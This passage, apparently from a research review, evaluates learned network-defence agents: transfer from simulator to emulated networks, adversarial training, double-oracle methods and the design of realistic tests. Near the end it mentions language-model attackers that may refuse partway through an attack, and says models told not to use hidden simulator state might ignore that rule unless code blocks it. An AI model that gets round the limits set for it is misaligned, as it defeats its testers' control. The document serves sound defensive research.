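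A few researchers have tested agents on emulated networks, where virtual machines run real operating systems and tools. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, trained defenders in a simulator and tested them on an emulated network of 37 virtual machines. Every earlier test of this kind that they found used fewer than ten. The network ran on Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's facility for security exercises. A program called Lore attacked it for two hours at a time while simulated users sent emails and opened files. The defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds and could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

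### What simulators leave out

In CAGE 2, the attacker gets one action between consecutive defender actions, but a real intruder can act at any time. If each command takes two seconds, an intruder can run 15 of them between two checks 30 seconds apart, which may be enough to take over a machine and copy its passwords. Hicks and colleagues note that some intruders gain access months or years before they attack, and an agent trained on short episodes cannot learn about consequences that come after the episode ends. They recommend simulators in which actions take varying amounts of time and can overlap, but the only example they give has been run only on a very small problem.

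Simulated alerts can also be more reliable than real ones. Some simulators give the defender what Hicks and colleagues call "magic" observations, such as a field showing whether a host is compromised, which no real sensor could reliably provide. Real alerts can also arrive late. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained a defender on eight virtual machines, where an intruder could gain root by rewriting a script that the machine ran on a schedule. No alert appeared until the next scheduled run, so an intruder who knew the schedule would know how long they had before an alert. In the Crate experiment, a software mistake meant the defenders never saw one type of suspicious event, a gap that an intruder could exploit repeatedly.

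Ordinary users make the alerts harder to interpret. In an attack that Du and Kiekintveld describe, an administrator's routine health check looks exactly like an intruder scanning for targets, and a backup job opens a remote session at the same time as the intruder does. An intruder could deliberately work during such jobs. Users can also undo the defender's actions. In an early version of the Crate experiment, the simulated users switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down.

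Real networks also change as organisations add and remove machines. Nyberg and colleagues criticise earlier tests for using defenders built for a fixed list of hosts, because these defenders would need retraining whenever the list changed. Their own defenders represent the network as a set of related objects, so the number of hosts can vary. Randomly removing some of three machines had no significant effect on the scores, but this was a mild test because one of the two attackers never targeted those machines. Defenders did worse on unfamiliar networks in *Beyond CAGE*, but more varied training may help. In *AI vs. AI*, a poster on British defence research, Miles describes defenders that did better on unfamiliar networks when they were trained on more networks. GPT-4 designed the networks, which had 24 computers on average.

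Simulators often assume that the defender's commands work. On Crate, some commands failed because Wazuh, the monitoring software that carried them, had full queues. Nyberg and colleagues had assumed that every command succeeded, so the defender could treat a machine as isolated when it was still connected. An intruder who can flood the queues with events might cause such failures on purpose.

Even a successful response can have unexpected effects. The first version of the blocking command also cut the machine off from the monitoring system, so the defender could no longer see activity on it. An intruder could have exploited this by provoking a block and then working unseen. The researchers also had to drop an action that deleted compromised user accounts, because Lore usually took over the root account and deleting it broke the machine.

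### How simulator-trained defenders did on 37 machines

The Crate experiment compared two learned defenders. Both trained on two million simulated steps with varying attackers, entry points and network layouts. One also trained with noise, with 1 per cent of suspicious events missing and 1 per cent of the reports false. A third defender followed a simple rule of responding to every alert it could act on, and a fourth did nothing. Nyberg and colleagues also asked five people experienced in analysing logs to defend the network with the same two commands.

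At each step, the score adds a penalty for every machine that is compromised or that the defender has shut down. The penalty for a compromised machine is the sum of its confidentiality and integrity ratings, and the penalty for a shutdown is the machine's availability rating. Blocking a machine's traffic carries half the penalty of shutting it down. For an ordinary office computer, the penalty per step is 7 points for a compromise and 5 for a shutdown.

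The attacker had two settings. The "guided" version ignored machines that were not on the fastest route to the payroll server, while the "exploratory" version chose targets more randomly and had more actions available. With simulated users present, the mean costs were as follows, where lower is better:

| Defender | Exploratory: attack | Exploratory: disruption | Exploratory: total | Guided: attack | Guided: disruption | Guided: total |
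|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Simple rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Learned without noise | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |
| Learned with noise | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |

Both learned defenders greatly reduced the harm from the exploratory attacker, so some of what they learned in the simulator was useful on real software. However, they disrupted the network far more than people did. Against the guided attacker, doing nothing was better than using any of the automated defenders. The defender trained with noise prevented 1,228 points of harm from this attacker but caused 4,157 points of disruption. Using it would have been worthwhile only for an organisation that gave harm from attacks at least about 3.4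 times the weight it has in the score.

Acting on a false alert carries a large penalty because the defender cannot undo either command. Two hours contain 240 checks, so shutting down a healthy office computer at the start adds 5 × 240 = 1,200 penalty points. Three such mistakes add more than letting the guided attacker run freely for the whole episode. Nyberg and colleagues measured false alerts by running the network without an attacker. On average, each type of suspicious event appeared falsely in 1.7 per cent of time steps without users and 3.3 per cent with them. Against the guided attacker, adding users increased the total penalty by about 80 per cent for the defender trained with noise and by 109 per cent for the other learned defender.

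Training with noise cut the total cost by 56 per cent against the guided attacker and 40 per cent against the exploratory one, even though the simulated noise was milder than the real noise. Only the defender trained with noise was more efficient overall than the simple rule, although Nyberg and colleagues conclude this of the learned defenders in general. The one trained without noise did worse than the rule against both attackers, with and without users.

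We can be less sure that the better learned defender beats doing nothing against the exploratory attacker. Nyberg and colleagues ran 134 episodes in total, about 30 for each automated defender. If those 30 were split evenly across four conditions (two attackers, each with and without users), each average comes from seven or eight episodes. The defender's standard deviation of 4,745 then gives a standard error of about 1,700, so its lead of 2,278 points could easily be due to chance. The human averages come from only three people against the guided attacker and two against the exploratory one, although the gap between people and the learned defenders is large.

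At one stage, a fault kept Lore from attacking properly, and the researchers thought the defenders were stopping its attacks. They found the fault when they tested doing nothing as a defence and it worked very well. After that, they ran Lore without a defender each day to check that it could still attack.

Lore did not learn to exploit a particular defender in either setting, yet the choice of setting affected the scores more than the presence of users or the removal of machines did. The results could therefore be much worse against an attacker trained to exploit false alerts.

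### Other attempts to transfer agents

Du and Kiekintveld report that CybORG originally had an emulator to match its simulator, and that agents trained in the simulator succeeded 66 per cent of the time in the emulator. According to *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), the simulator was unrealistic because it left out network delays, and the emulator because it could not handle large networks. Hicks and colleagues list the lack of an emulator in the CAGE 2 version of CybORG among the reasons CyberWheel's developers built a new system with both a simulator and an emulator. However, *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cautions that CyberWheel's reported results still depend on particular scenarios and on assumptions about the detectors.

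Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*. Their system, CyGIL, generates a simulator automatically, and they report that agents trained in it transferred fully to CyGIL's emulated network. This suggests that a simulator can be accurate enough when its designers match it closely to one network. The result does not show that the agents would work on a different network or against an opponent missing from the simulator.

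Other reports give little detail. The attacker in *NASimEmu* (2023) trained in a simulator and then broke into a network of ten virtual hosts, reaching sensitive data within 17 steps. Some of its actions failed because connections were unreliable, and it occasionally ran a pointless scan. This was one demonstration, so it gives no success rate. A poster by Miles describes a British system called CAESAR, in which the attacker uses Cobalt Strike, a commercial hacking tool, and the defender acts through Elastic's security software. It reports a first successful transfer from simulation to emulation, but no scores. Hicks and colleagues mention another British project that moved a defender from a simulator called PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, a system of virtual machines and hardware. The transfer had some success, but only after a lot of engineering work.

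Moving an agent between two simulators can be difficult too. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained attackers in CyberWheel and tested them in another simulator, NetSecGame, without further training. They tried three ways of connecting the agent to the new simulator. The crudest simply matched up the inputs and actions by their position in a list. The second translated them into common stages of an attack, such as finding a service or exploiting it. The third added a neural network that learned to make observations from the two simulators look alike. The attackers had 25 steps to win, and the results cover 1,500 episodes for each method:

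| Connection | Win rate in CyberWheel | Win rate in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| By position | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| By stage of attack | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| By stage, with the added network | 60.5% | 45.2% |

An attacker that almost always won in CyberWheel won less than half the time in NetSecGame. Saika and colleagues emphasise that the added network reduced this difference from 51.7 to 15.3 percentage points. But the difference shrank because the attacker won less often in CyberWheel, and its win rate in NetSecGame also fell slightly. A small difference between a simulator and its target therefore does not by itself show that an attacker transfers well.

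In a third simulator, CyberBattleSim, the attacker won all 20 episodes with the added network and none without it. Without the network, the attacker did nothing useful because the same input meant different things in the two simulators. Almost any defender would have looked robust against such an attacker.

Saika and colleagues also report that, on virtual machines, the transferred attackers behaved much like attackers trained for that setting. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, a measure that is zero for identical behaviour, was 0.085. Attackers that behave similarly may still differ in how successful they are, and the researchers leave full results on virtual machines for future work.

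### Training directly on real software

Du and Kiekintveld avoided the transfer problem by training their defender directly on the virtual machines, but this is slow. The defender acts every five seconds, so a 100-step episode takes more than eight minutes, and restoring the machines afterwards takes another 35 to 90 seconds. Even with eight copies of the network running for three days, the defender could complete only about 4,000 episodes.

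FOE-Dreamer gets more from each episode by learning a world model, its own simulation of the network, and doing most of its training there. The world model separates changes that the defender causes from changes that users cause, and another network predicts the attacker's next action and target. In the tests, the attacker was either "avoidant", meaning that it left any machine that looked like a trap, or "enticed", meaning that it took risks for valuable targets. The mean returns over five training runs, where closer to zero is better, were:

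| Defender | Avoidant attacker | Enticed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| Rainbow, a standard learning algorithm | −102 | −76 |
| Hand-written rule | −138 | −88 |
| No defence | −178 | −285 |

The results show that a learned defender can beat a hand-written rule on real software after three days of training. The comparison with Rainbow is less fair, because only FOE-Dreamer had access to the attacker's true actions and targets during training. Once trained, FOE-Dreamer does not need this information, but an organisation training it on its own network would have no such record of what real intruders did.

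Du and Kiekintveld tested the defender only against the two scripted attackers it had trained against, so the scores do not measure how well it would handle an unfamiliar one. They also found failures that an attacker might learn to cause. Against the avoidant attacker, the defender sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting machines before it had identified which attacker it faced, which disrupted users for no benefit. Against the enticed attacker, it sometimes used both of its decoys in the first 30 steps and had none left when the attacker moved to another machine.

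### Is anyone using these defenders?

Rice and colleagues knew of no production defender with learned responses, and the transfer experiments provide no counterexample. Du and Kiekintveld trained their defender in what they call an "operational network", which is an emulated network with scripted users and attackers. They leave transfer to a production network for future work. Nyberg and colleagues describe their approach as far from practical for a real organisation, mainly because it is so sensitive to false alerts.

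Titles can also suggest more realism than the experiments have. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) reports research in the CAGE 4 simulator. Acuto, Maskell and D. put "realistic, unseen networks" in the subtitle of *Defending the unknown* but use Yawning Titan, which they call simplistic. According to Du and Kiekintveld, a 2025 review by Vyas, Mavroudis and Burnap covers more than 20 training environments and identifies realistic environments and transfer to real networks as the field's biggest open problems.

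### How do simulated attackers compare with real ones?

The attackers in these experiments are much more limited than human intruders. Du and Kiekintveld give theirs six kinds of action and four kinds of vulnerability to exploit. They explicitly exclude attackers that learn from the deployed defender, attacks on the learned policy itself, and insiders whose actions look like authorised use. The network in their experiment resembles the one in the Equifax breach, where a single unpatched web server gave intruders access to 48 database hosts and the records of 147 million people. The simulated attack follows a similar path, but a human intruder who found that path blocked could look for a vulnerability that the test left out.

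AI systems can now carry out long attacks too. The UK AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that an AI model had completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May that a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better, but either success rate would be a serious threat if the attacker could try repeatedly. An attacker with a 30 per cent chance of success per attempt would have about an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Later attempts could be harder if a defender isolated machines, or easier if the attacker learned from its failures. Such tests provide evidence about a learned defender only if it is responding during the attack.

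Attackers built on language models can also make a defender look better than it is. Saika and colleagues note that these models may carry out several steps of an attack and then refuse to continue because of their safety training. A tester who counted the refusal as a successful defence would overestimate the defender, since a criminal might use a model without such restrictions.

### Why simulators are still useful

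Speed is the main advantage of simulators. Miles reports that training agents in CAESAR's simulator and then transferring them was more than 1,000 times faster than training on a real system. Bates and colleagues trained 25 MiniCAGE defenders for each reward, with 2.5 million steps per defender. If each step took five seconds and eight copies of a network ran in parallel, training one defender would take about 18 days, and training all 25 one after another would take about 15 months.

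Searching for damaging attackers also takes many episodes. The planner in *Trident* attacked each CAGE 4 defender 2,400 times before the final test. On Crate, each episode lasts two hours and follows a half-hour wait for the network to settle, so running 2,400 episodes one after another would take 250 days. Without simulators, researchers would probably use weaker attackers, which would make the tests less informative despite the more realistic machines.

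Simulators are also safe, and experiments in them are easier to repeat. A defender can learn from disastrous mistakes without cutting off real users, and researchers can run two defenders on the same simulated network. Emulated networks can change in ways researchers didn't intend. In the FOE-Dreamer experiment, the simulated users in different copies of the network sometimes got out of sync when a machine ran slowly. On Crate, a technical mishap once wiped the entire network.

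Building a realistic system too early can make problems harder to find. Hicks and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest version that keeps the essential decisions, checking it against real software, and adding complexity gradually. A simple simulator is especially useful for finding weaknesses. For example, KEEP's losses in CAGE 4 rose sharply against the impact-focused attacker. Unless that failure comes from a quirk of the simulator, a real network's late alerts and failed commands are unlikely to make such an attacker easier to stop. A good score is weaker evidence of how a defender will do on a real network, because the defender may depend on conditions that real networks lack.

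## Does training against adversaries solve the problem?

The obvious response to a successful attack is to train the defender against it and then look for another. Researchers call this alternating training when they repeat it in rounds, as in the ATLA defence for simulated robots. ATLA made the robots harder to attack, but Go programs trained in a similar way still lost most games to new adversaries. McFadden and colleagues recommend this kind of training for security agents, followed by tests against strategies the agents did not face in training.

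Alternating training can cycle between attackers without end, as the MiniCAGE scores from the attacker swap illustrate. The defender trained on B-line does worse against Meander, scoring −104.1, while the one trained on Meander does worse against B-line, scoring −79.0. Developers who kept retraining the defender on whichever script did more damage would therefore switch back and forth between the two. This assumes that a retrained defender scores the same as one trained from scratch on the latest script alone, but neural networks do often forget earlier training.

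In self-play, both sides learn at the same time. A Go program can play against copies of itself, but in network defence the two sides have different actions, so a separate attacker and defender learn from each other. In *Fixed Points in Cyber Space*, Schroeder de Witt, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a traffic classifier alongside an attacker that disguised malicious traffic. The attacker soon learned to fool the classifier reliably, but then its success collapsed. The classifier recovered briefly before settling at a reward of about 0.4, where 1 means classifying every sample correctly. The researchers could not explain why it settled there. They also warn that an attacker could exploit a classifier's forgetting by using one kind of traffic for a long time and then switching to another.

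*Fictitious self-play* reduces the circling by training each side against the average of its opponent's past strategies, so the defender keeps training against old attacks.

### Double oracle, step by step

Double oracle also keeps the old policies, but it calculates how much weight each one deserves. An "oracle" here is any procedure that returns a best response. The method works as follows:

1. Start with a few policies for each side and estimate the return for every pairing.
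2. Solve the game restricted to these policies. The solution gives each side a *mixed strategy*, a set of probabilities for choosing among its policies, such that neither side can gain by changing its own probabilities alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.
3. Find the attacker's best response to the defender's mixed strategy, and the defender's best response to the attacker's. These searches cover all possible policies, including those not yet in the table.
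4. If either response improves on the current solution, add it to the table and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

If the number of possible policies is finite and every best response is exact, the method must end at an equilibrium of the full game, because each round adds a missing policy until neither side can improve by switching. But the number of policies can be finite and still too large for any computer to list them all. A CAGE 2 defender without memory, for example, has to assign one of 145 actions to each possible pattern of 52 bits.

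*Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, generalises double oracle to problems of this size. It uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response in step 3, and the researcher can choose other ways to weight the policies in step 2.

### An example with three defenders

The MiniCAGE scores are enough to work through step 2:

| Defender trained on | Return against B-line | Return against Meander | Worse of the two |
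|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −104.1 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −79.0 |
| Mixture | −40.2 | −79.2 | −79.2 |

The best single choice is the defender trained on Meander, which guarantees an expected return of −79.0 against these two scripts. A security team could do better by choosing a defender at random before each episode. If it uses the Meander-trained defender with probability p and the mixture-trained one otherwise, the expected returns are

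against B-line: −79.0p − 40.2(1 − p) = −40.2 − 38.8p

against Meander: −61.0p − 79.2(1 − p) = −79.2 + 18.2p

Raising p increases the return against Meander and reduces it against B-line, so the worse of the two returns is highest where they are equal. This happens at p = 39/57, or about 68 per cent, where both returns are about −66.7. The random choice raises the worst-case return by about 12 points without further training.

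No other combination of the three defenders does better. If the attacker uses B-line 32 per cent of the time and Meander otherwise, the Meander-trained and mixture-trained defenders both score −66.7, while the B-line-trained defender scores about −77. The solution therefore leaves out the B-line-trained defender.

The guarantee depends on the attacker not knowing which defender it faces. An attacker that could recognise the defender from its early responses would use B-line against the Meander-trained one and Meander against the other. This would lower the expected return to about −79.1 and eliminate the whole benefit of mixing.

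The scores are also uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the Meander-trained defender against B-line runs from −97.2 to −60.9, and if the true score is at the favourable end, mixing would not help. A good search in step 3 would probably find a defender far better than any mix of these three, since KEEP did far better against both scripts, although it was tested in the original simulator.

### One new attacker

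Now suppose the attacker's search in step 3 finds a new policy. In this invented example, it holds the B-line-trained defender to −90, the Meander-trained one to −120 and the mixture-trained one to −150. Against the 68/32 mix, the expected return is

0.684 × (−120) + 0.316 × (−150) ≈ −129.5

The guarantee of −66.7 no longer holds, because it covered only the two attackers in the table. The size of the drop is the defender's *exploitability*, the extra damage that a best response does compared with the current solution:

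exploitability = J(defender's mix, attacker's mix) − minimum of J(defender's mix, attacker) over every permitted attacker

If the new attacker is the true best response, the exploitability is −66.7 + 129.5, or about 63 points. Researchers often add what the defender could gain by changing its own strategy. This total is zero only at an equilibrium.

In the solution to the enlarged table, the team uses the B-line-trained defender about 81 per cent of the time and the Meander-trained one 19 per cent, which guarantees about −95.8 against all three attackers. The B-line-trained defender had no weight before and is now the main defence. Double oracle keeps policies it is not currently using because they can become useful later, as this one did.

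### Moving-target defence

Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, applied double oracle to a defence that keeps changing the network's configuration so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. The attacker tries to take over ten servers by probing them. A probe succeeds with probability

1 − e^(−0.05 × (earlier probes + 1))

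The first probe on a server therefore has about a 5 per cent chance of success, and the tenth has about a 39 per cent chance if the first nine failed. The defender can reinstall a server, which removes the attacker and erases its progress but takes the server offline for seven steps.

Both sides began with simple hand-written policies and then used deep Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to find new responses, each of which took about an hour and a half to train. The returns stopped changing after about four responses from each side. In six runs with the same settings, including three that started from policies that did nothing, the defender scored between 87.3 and 90.2 points. A network with no attack and no defence scores 98.2. This suggests that the starting policies mattered little, but all six runs used the same learning algorithm and could have missed the same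 attacks.

A hand-written rule beat the trained defender by 0.9 to 5.2 points against each of three active scripted attackers. The rule reinstalls a server after a certain number of probes or after a period without any. The trained defender was trained against an opponent that adapts, so a fairer comparison would train a new attacker against each of the two defenders and compare their losses. The defender also saw every probe in these experiments, which makes the task easier than on a network where some scans go unnoticed.

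### Larger networks

*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) presents a simulator for this kind of analysis and models Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against critical infrastructure in the United States. The main experiments used about ten devices and episodes of 30 steps. At the start of an episode, 40 per cent of the devices were compromised, and devices joined and left the network during it. The defender earned points for completed work and lost points for compromised machines and for its own actions.

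Their version of PSRO is called DOAR. In each step, it scores the possible actions on each device separately, picks a promising one for each, and merges them into one joint action. The table gives the defender's payoff against the attacker that DOAR trained. In the last column, the attacker also has a *zero-day*, an exploit the defender does not know about:

| Defence | Known exploits only | With a zero-day |
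|---|---|---|
| Trained with DOAR | −14.7 | −32.4 |
| None | −38.4 | −108.4 |
| Scan every 7 days, reset every 30 | −442.2 | −1,500.1 |

The researchers valued completed work differently in the two settings, so the columns are not comparable. Within each column, the trained defence is clearly the best. Lanier and Vorobeychik take this, and similar results for the attacker, as confirmation that the two strategies are close to an equilibrium. But they compared the strategies with only a few simple alternatives, including a fixed schedule that did far worse than no defence. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by switching to any other permitted policy, and a newly trained attacker would be a much harder test of this than random actions.

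The results also show why an attacker from one equilibrium is a poor test of other defenders. Against the fixed schedule, the trained attacker earned 840 points, while one that acted at random earned about 1,044. The trained attacker had learned to beat the trained defender, so testing the fixed schedule properly would require an attacker trained against that schedule.

An equilibrium defender may also defend very little. When Lanier and Vorobeychik raised the penalty for defensive actions far enough, the defender stopped taking them entirely. That can be optimal under the model's payoffs, but a hospital that set the value of its patient records too low in the model would get a defender that left them exposed.

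A successor from February 2026, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, extends the method to 10,000 devices. The new algorithm, MetaDOAR, learns which devices look most relevant and considers actions only on those. The number it considers grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so at 10,000 devices each side chooses among just four at each step. The mean payoffs per device were:

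| Devices | DOAR | Best other method | MetaDOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.88 ± 24.86 | 50.01 ± 25.00 | 51.52 ± 23.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.070 ± 0.020 | 0.070 ± 0.020 | 0.140 ± 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 ± 0.001 | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 0.010 ± 0.002 |

The error bars come from only two training seeds, and at ten devices they are far wider than MetaDOAR's lead. The payoffs appear to be averages over the attacker and the defender. In a *zero-sum* game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, that average would be zero. The positive figures therefore suggest that the experiments did not use the zero-sum game that the paper formally describes. A higher average could come from a more successful attacker, so the table is evidence that the method scales but not that its defenders are more robust.

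### Choosing when to respond

In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, Hammar and Stadler (2023) simplified the problem enough to prove what form a best response takes. Their attacker decides only when to begin an intrusion and when to end it. The defender has seven measures, ordered from revoking user certificates to blocking all outside traffic, and at each step it either takes the next one or waits. Acting too early disrupts legitimate users, but waiting gives the intruder more time.

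The defender sees only security alerts, from which it calculates the probability that an intrusion is under way. Hammar and Stadler proved that the defender has a best response in which it takes its next measure once this probability passes a threshold, which depends on how many measures remain. The proof assumes that higher alert levels are, in a technical sense, stronger evidence of an intrusion. Under further conditions, the attacker has a best response of a similar form. Searching for a best response therefore means adjusting only seven numbers for the defender and 14 for the attacker, rather than the thousands of weights in a typical neural network.

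Their algorithm, T-FP, is a version of fictitious self-play that estimates exploitability after each round and stops when it is low enough. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022), reports that exploitability converged, and faster than with a comparison algorithm. The strategies also performed almost as well on an emulated network as in simulation.

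This is the strongest of these equilibrium results, because the proof limits what the search can miss. The attacker in the model also sees everything the defender sees and knows the defender's past actions. But it follows predefined steps once the intrusion begins, whereas a real intruder could switch to an exploit that sets off fewer alerts. The model assumes a fixed pattern of alerts during an intrusion, so even an exploitability of zero would not show that the defender can withstand that attack.

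### What a learned best response can miss

Most network-defence problems have no such proof, and the attacker in step 3 is whatever reinforcement learning happens to find. Eghtesad and colleagues note that double oracle then loses its guarantee of convergence, although their own runs settled down. Returns can also stop changing because the training method has run out of ideas, even when a damaging attack remains. The measured exploitability is too low by exactly the amount that the search missed:

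true exploitability = measured exploitability + extra damage that the true best response would do

The last term can be very large. In the *Trident* experiments, the trained planner lowered the retrained KEEP's score by about 1,770 points more than the PPO-trained attacker did. A researcher who used only PPO as the oracle would therefore have missed at least that much possible damage. Against HMARL4, the PPO attacker did less harm than the script, so there would have been no reason to add it, and double oracle might have stopped.

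This problem is hard to notice when the same training method is used to find the attackers and to measure the final exploitability. If the method can't learn a certain kind of attack, neither the defender's training nor the final test will include it. Lanier and Vorobeychik point out that DOAR has a gap of this kind, because choosing an action for each device separately can miss attacks that work only in combination, such as hitting two slightly vulnerable machines together.

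MetaDOAR may add another gap by ignoring most devices. Lanier and Vorobeychik prove a limit on the resulting loss:

loss from ignoring devices ≤ (largest value lost in any one state) / (1 − γ)

The paper uses γ = 0.99, so ignoring an action worth one point more than the best remaining one could reduce the agent's total by up to 100 points over time. The proof also assumes perfect knowledge of how much each action is worth, which the trained system does not have. Double oracle would still end near an equilibrium if the limit on the loss were known and small, but the paper does not measure that limit.

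### When the attacker's gain is not the defender's loss

In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the defender a minimum payoff against every attacker in the game, because any attacker that does more harm also gets a higher payoff. Real conflicts are often *general-sum*, meaning the two sides' payoffs do not cancel out. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give the example of an intruder building a botnet, a group of infected machines it controls. The intruder and the defender both want the network to keep running, since a noticeable failure might lead the defender to shut everything down.

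An equilibrium of a general-sum game does not give the defender the same guarantee. Suppose the defender loses 100 points if a server crashes, but a thief gains nothing from crashing it. The thief has no reason to crash the server, so the equilibrium defender may leave it unprotected. The attacker's measured exploitability gain can be zero because the thief can't earn any more, even though the defender could still lose 100 points to a vandal. Researchers can avoid this by giving the attacker the defender's reward with the sign reversed. The guarantee then covers the vandal, but the defender may put too much effort into stopping attacks that few intruders would want to make.

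General-sum games can also have several equilibria with different payoffs, and double oracle finds only one of them. A defender trained for one equilibrium may do badly if the attacker plays a strategy from another. The six moving-target runs gave similar results, which suggests that this mattered little in that game, but the same may not hold for other games.

An equilibrium can also break down when the network or the available attacks change. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that retraining a classifier once made it resist most further attacks of the same kind, as long as the attacker could make only small changes to its traffic. They doubt this would last, because real attackers can easily make much larger changes. With another attack method, changes of about 1 per cent of a feature's normal variation fooled a classifier 15 per cent of the time, and changes ten times as large did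 so 97 per cent of the time.

They also trained classifiers on traffic from Locked Shields, a large annual cyber-defence exercise. A classifier trained on the 2017 data misclassified 1.5 per cent of that year's samples and 3.2 per cent of the 2018 samples. Both normal and malicious traffic had changed, and the researchers could not tell how much of the change came from attackers adapting. These experiments used traffic classifiers rather than agents that respond to intrusions, but such agents often rely on similar alerts.

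CyGym lets devices come and go during the game and gives the attacker an unknown exploit. The defender can prepare for this uncertainty because the model specifies how often devices arrive and which exploits the attacker might have. An attacker with an exploit outside that set would be new in the same sense as the invented attacker in the MiniCAGE example.

### Is an approximate answer still worth having?

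Advocates of these methods can accept these limits and still argue that an approximate exploitability is better evidence than a score against one script. Hammar and Stadler object that most earlier work trained defenders against static attackers, leaving little known about how those defenders would handle an attacker that adapts. *Beyond CAGE* notes that CybORG lets researchers build their own attackers, although the challenge limited attackers to three fixed strategies. The narrow tests were therefore partly the organisers' choice and not only a limit of the simulator.

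The argument is convincing for testing. Every attacker found in step 3 is an actual attack on the current defender, so high exploitability proves that the defender has a weakness in the simulator. A score against B-line would reveal that weakness only if B-line exploited it. Low exploitability is less conclusive, but it at least means that a search took place, and other researchers can repeat it with a larger budget or a different algorithm. They can also use the attackers it produces to test later defenders.

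It is less clear that adversarial training produces better defenders for real networks. The moving-target and CyGym experiments compare their trained defenders mainly with simple rules, and a defender that does well against its training partners may still fail against an attacker trained by another method. To test this, researchers would need to freeze the defender and train new attackers against it using a method not used in its training, then do the same with a defender trained only against scripted attackers. If the first defender loses much less, it has learned more than how to beat attackers from one oracle.

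## What would a realistic evaluation need?

Three papers from 2026 contain much of the published advice on testing learned network defenders. Hicks and colleagues discuss how to build realistic environments, McFadden and colleagues how to avoid common experimental faults, and Rice and colleagues what to disclose with a score. The advice on environments comes from specialists' notes and discussions at a workshop, so it is informed opinion rather than experimental evidence. The papers say little about how to check that an attack was strong enough to count as a test. The experiments on CAGE 2 and CAGE 4 suggest ways to fill this gap and others:

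| Step | Recommended in these papers | Inferred from the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Write a threat model | State the attacker's goals and tactics and what needs protecting (Hicks and colleagues) | State how much the attacker may practise |
| Use several attackers | Include adaptive attackers and strategies absent from training (Hicks and colleagues, McFadden and colleagues) | Add knowledge and practice one at a time |
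| Check that each attack works | – | Try it on defenders with planted weaknesses |
| Measure damage at several budgets | – | Plot a curve for each defender |
| Change the network | Vary the layout (Hicks and colleagues, McFadden and colleagues) | Keep some layouts secret until the final test |
| Compare with simple defenders | Use random actions, and other methods with equal information (McFadden and colleagues) | Train a new attacker against each one |
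| Measure security outcomes | Look beyond return to activity on the network (Hicks and colleagues) | Count false-alarm disruption with no attacker present |
| Repeat the training | Use at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims (McFadden and colleagues) | Choose which copy to test before seeing the scores |
| Disclose the details | Follow a five-item checklist (Rice and colleagues) | Add the attack budget |

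### The threat model comes first

Hicks and colleagues recommend describing the problem before building a simulator. The description should cover the network, the services that must stay available, the attacker, and what the defender can and cannot do. It should also list what the designers are unsure about, such as how often the defender will mistake harmless software for malware. McFadden and colleagues add that every study should summarise what deployment would require, including the defender's privileges and training budget.

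Testers should decide on the threat model before they see any scores, or they may be tempted to rule out an attack because it succeeded. They should also justify every limit on the attacker by cost or access. Shah and colleagues' alert-queue defender failed once the attacker could send alerts in batches of 30 instead of 60, and nothing on a real network would have enforced the original limit.

### From fixed scripts to full knowledge

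A tester can then run a series of attackers, each with an advantage that the previous one lacked:

| Attacker | What it knows about the defender | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Sleep in CAGE 2 |
| Standard script | Nothing | The CAGE 4 finite-state attacker |
| Unseen scripts | Nothing | The impact-focused attacker |
| Trained against other defenders | What defenders tend to do | *Trident*'s planners, if moved to a new defender |
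| Trained against this defender | Its own logs from a fixed number of practice episodes | *Trident*'s planners |
| Trained with full knowledge | The defender's weights and the true state of the network | PA-AD, outside network defence, which had the weights |

The increase in damage from one row to the next shows roughly how much each advantage helps the attacker. The rows also provide a check on the attacker's training, because an attacker can always ignore extra knowledge. If the attacker with full knowledge does less damage than the one with limited knowledge, its training has failed to find the best attack.

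A realistic evaluation has to enforce its limits on knowledge. The prompts in *Trident* forbid the language models to use hidden parts of the simulator, such as whether a host is a decoy. A tester should also block such access in code, because a language model might not follow its instructions.

### Does the attack work on a weak defender?

Testers can check an attack by running it against defenders known to be weak. The simplest controls are no defence and a defender that acts at random. Both are easy to beat, so testers should also plant weaknesses in copies of a good defender. One copy might never restore a particular server, and another might ignore alerts from one subnet.

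Suppose a tester makes 20 such copies and trains an attacker against each without revealing the weakness. An attack succeeds if it does more damage to the weakened copy than to the original, by a margin the tester sets beforehand. If attacks succeed on 18 copies, the estimated detection rate is 90 per cent.

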